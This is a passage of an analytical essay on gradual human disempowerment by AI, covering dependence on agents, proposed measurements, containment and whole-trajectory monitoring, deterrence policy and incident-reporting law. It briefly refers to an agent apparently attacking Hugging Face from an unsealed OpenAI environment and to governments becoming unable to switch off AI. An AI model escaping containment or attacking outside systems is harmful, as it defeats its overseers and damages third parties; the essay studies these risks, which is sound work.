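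Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over decisions to AI is not yet disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A wholesaler whose agents make 99% of its decisions may meet these conditions, while one whose agents make only 60% may not if no one remaining can do the agents' work.

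A comparison between organisations could help decide between Ellul's explanation and Dafoe's. A city water company has no rivals for its customers. If it uses the same agents as the wholesaler but keeps its skilled staff, competition probably explains the wholesaler's dependence. If it becomes dependent just as quickly, people evidently give up their skills for efficiency even when no competitor forces them to, as Ellul thought. The comparison would need many pairs of firms, since a water company may also face pressure from a mayor who wants to cut the budget.

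The claim about labour is harder to test, because labour's share of US output has stayed steady and few countries offer a contrast. If that share fell by half and governments still treated their citizens as well as before, Kulveit and colleagues would have to reconsider. They want researchers to start measuring now, and suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of laws. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same request for armies. Officers might lose authority through changes too small for anyone to notice at the time, so researchers would have to start before the changes do and follow the same units for years.

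### Remedies

People who fear misaligned agents mainly want stronger containment and closer supervision. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, whereas the environment OpenAI used was not truly sealed. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, instead of each step by itself, should be standard practice. These measures would have helped Hugging Face, though readers of Heidegger may see the will to mastery in them. They would not help a wholesaler whose agents behave perfectly but whose last buyer has retired.

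Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that does so, keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and use AI to make their own economies and armies more competitive. The third recommendation fits badly with their account of erosion, in which people gradually lose control because armies and firms adopt AI to avoid falling behind. They want people to keep meaningful control over military decisions, but a government that follows all their advice may avoid a reckless race to superintelligence and still end up unable to switch off its AI systems.

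Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax the income from AI to pay for people's work. They expect companies to evade such rules, especially costly ones, and regard them as stopgaps that need international agreement. They also warn that if AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with the proceeds, a popular remedy, people will lose their leverage as taxpayers and depend on the state for their income. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

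Supervisors of either kind need to know what has gone wrong. Booth reports that no law obliged OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The state laws in California and New York require companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said his original version would have covered the attack, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Even his version would not help a regulator find the dependent wholesaler, because a firm that slowly loses the ability to buy food without its agents has no incident to report.
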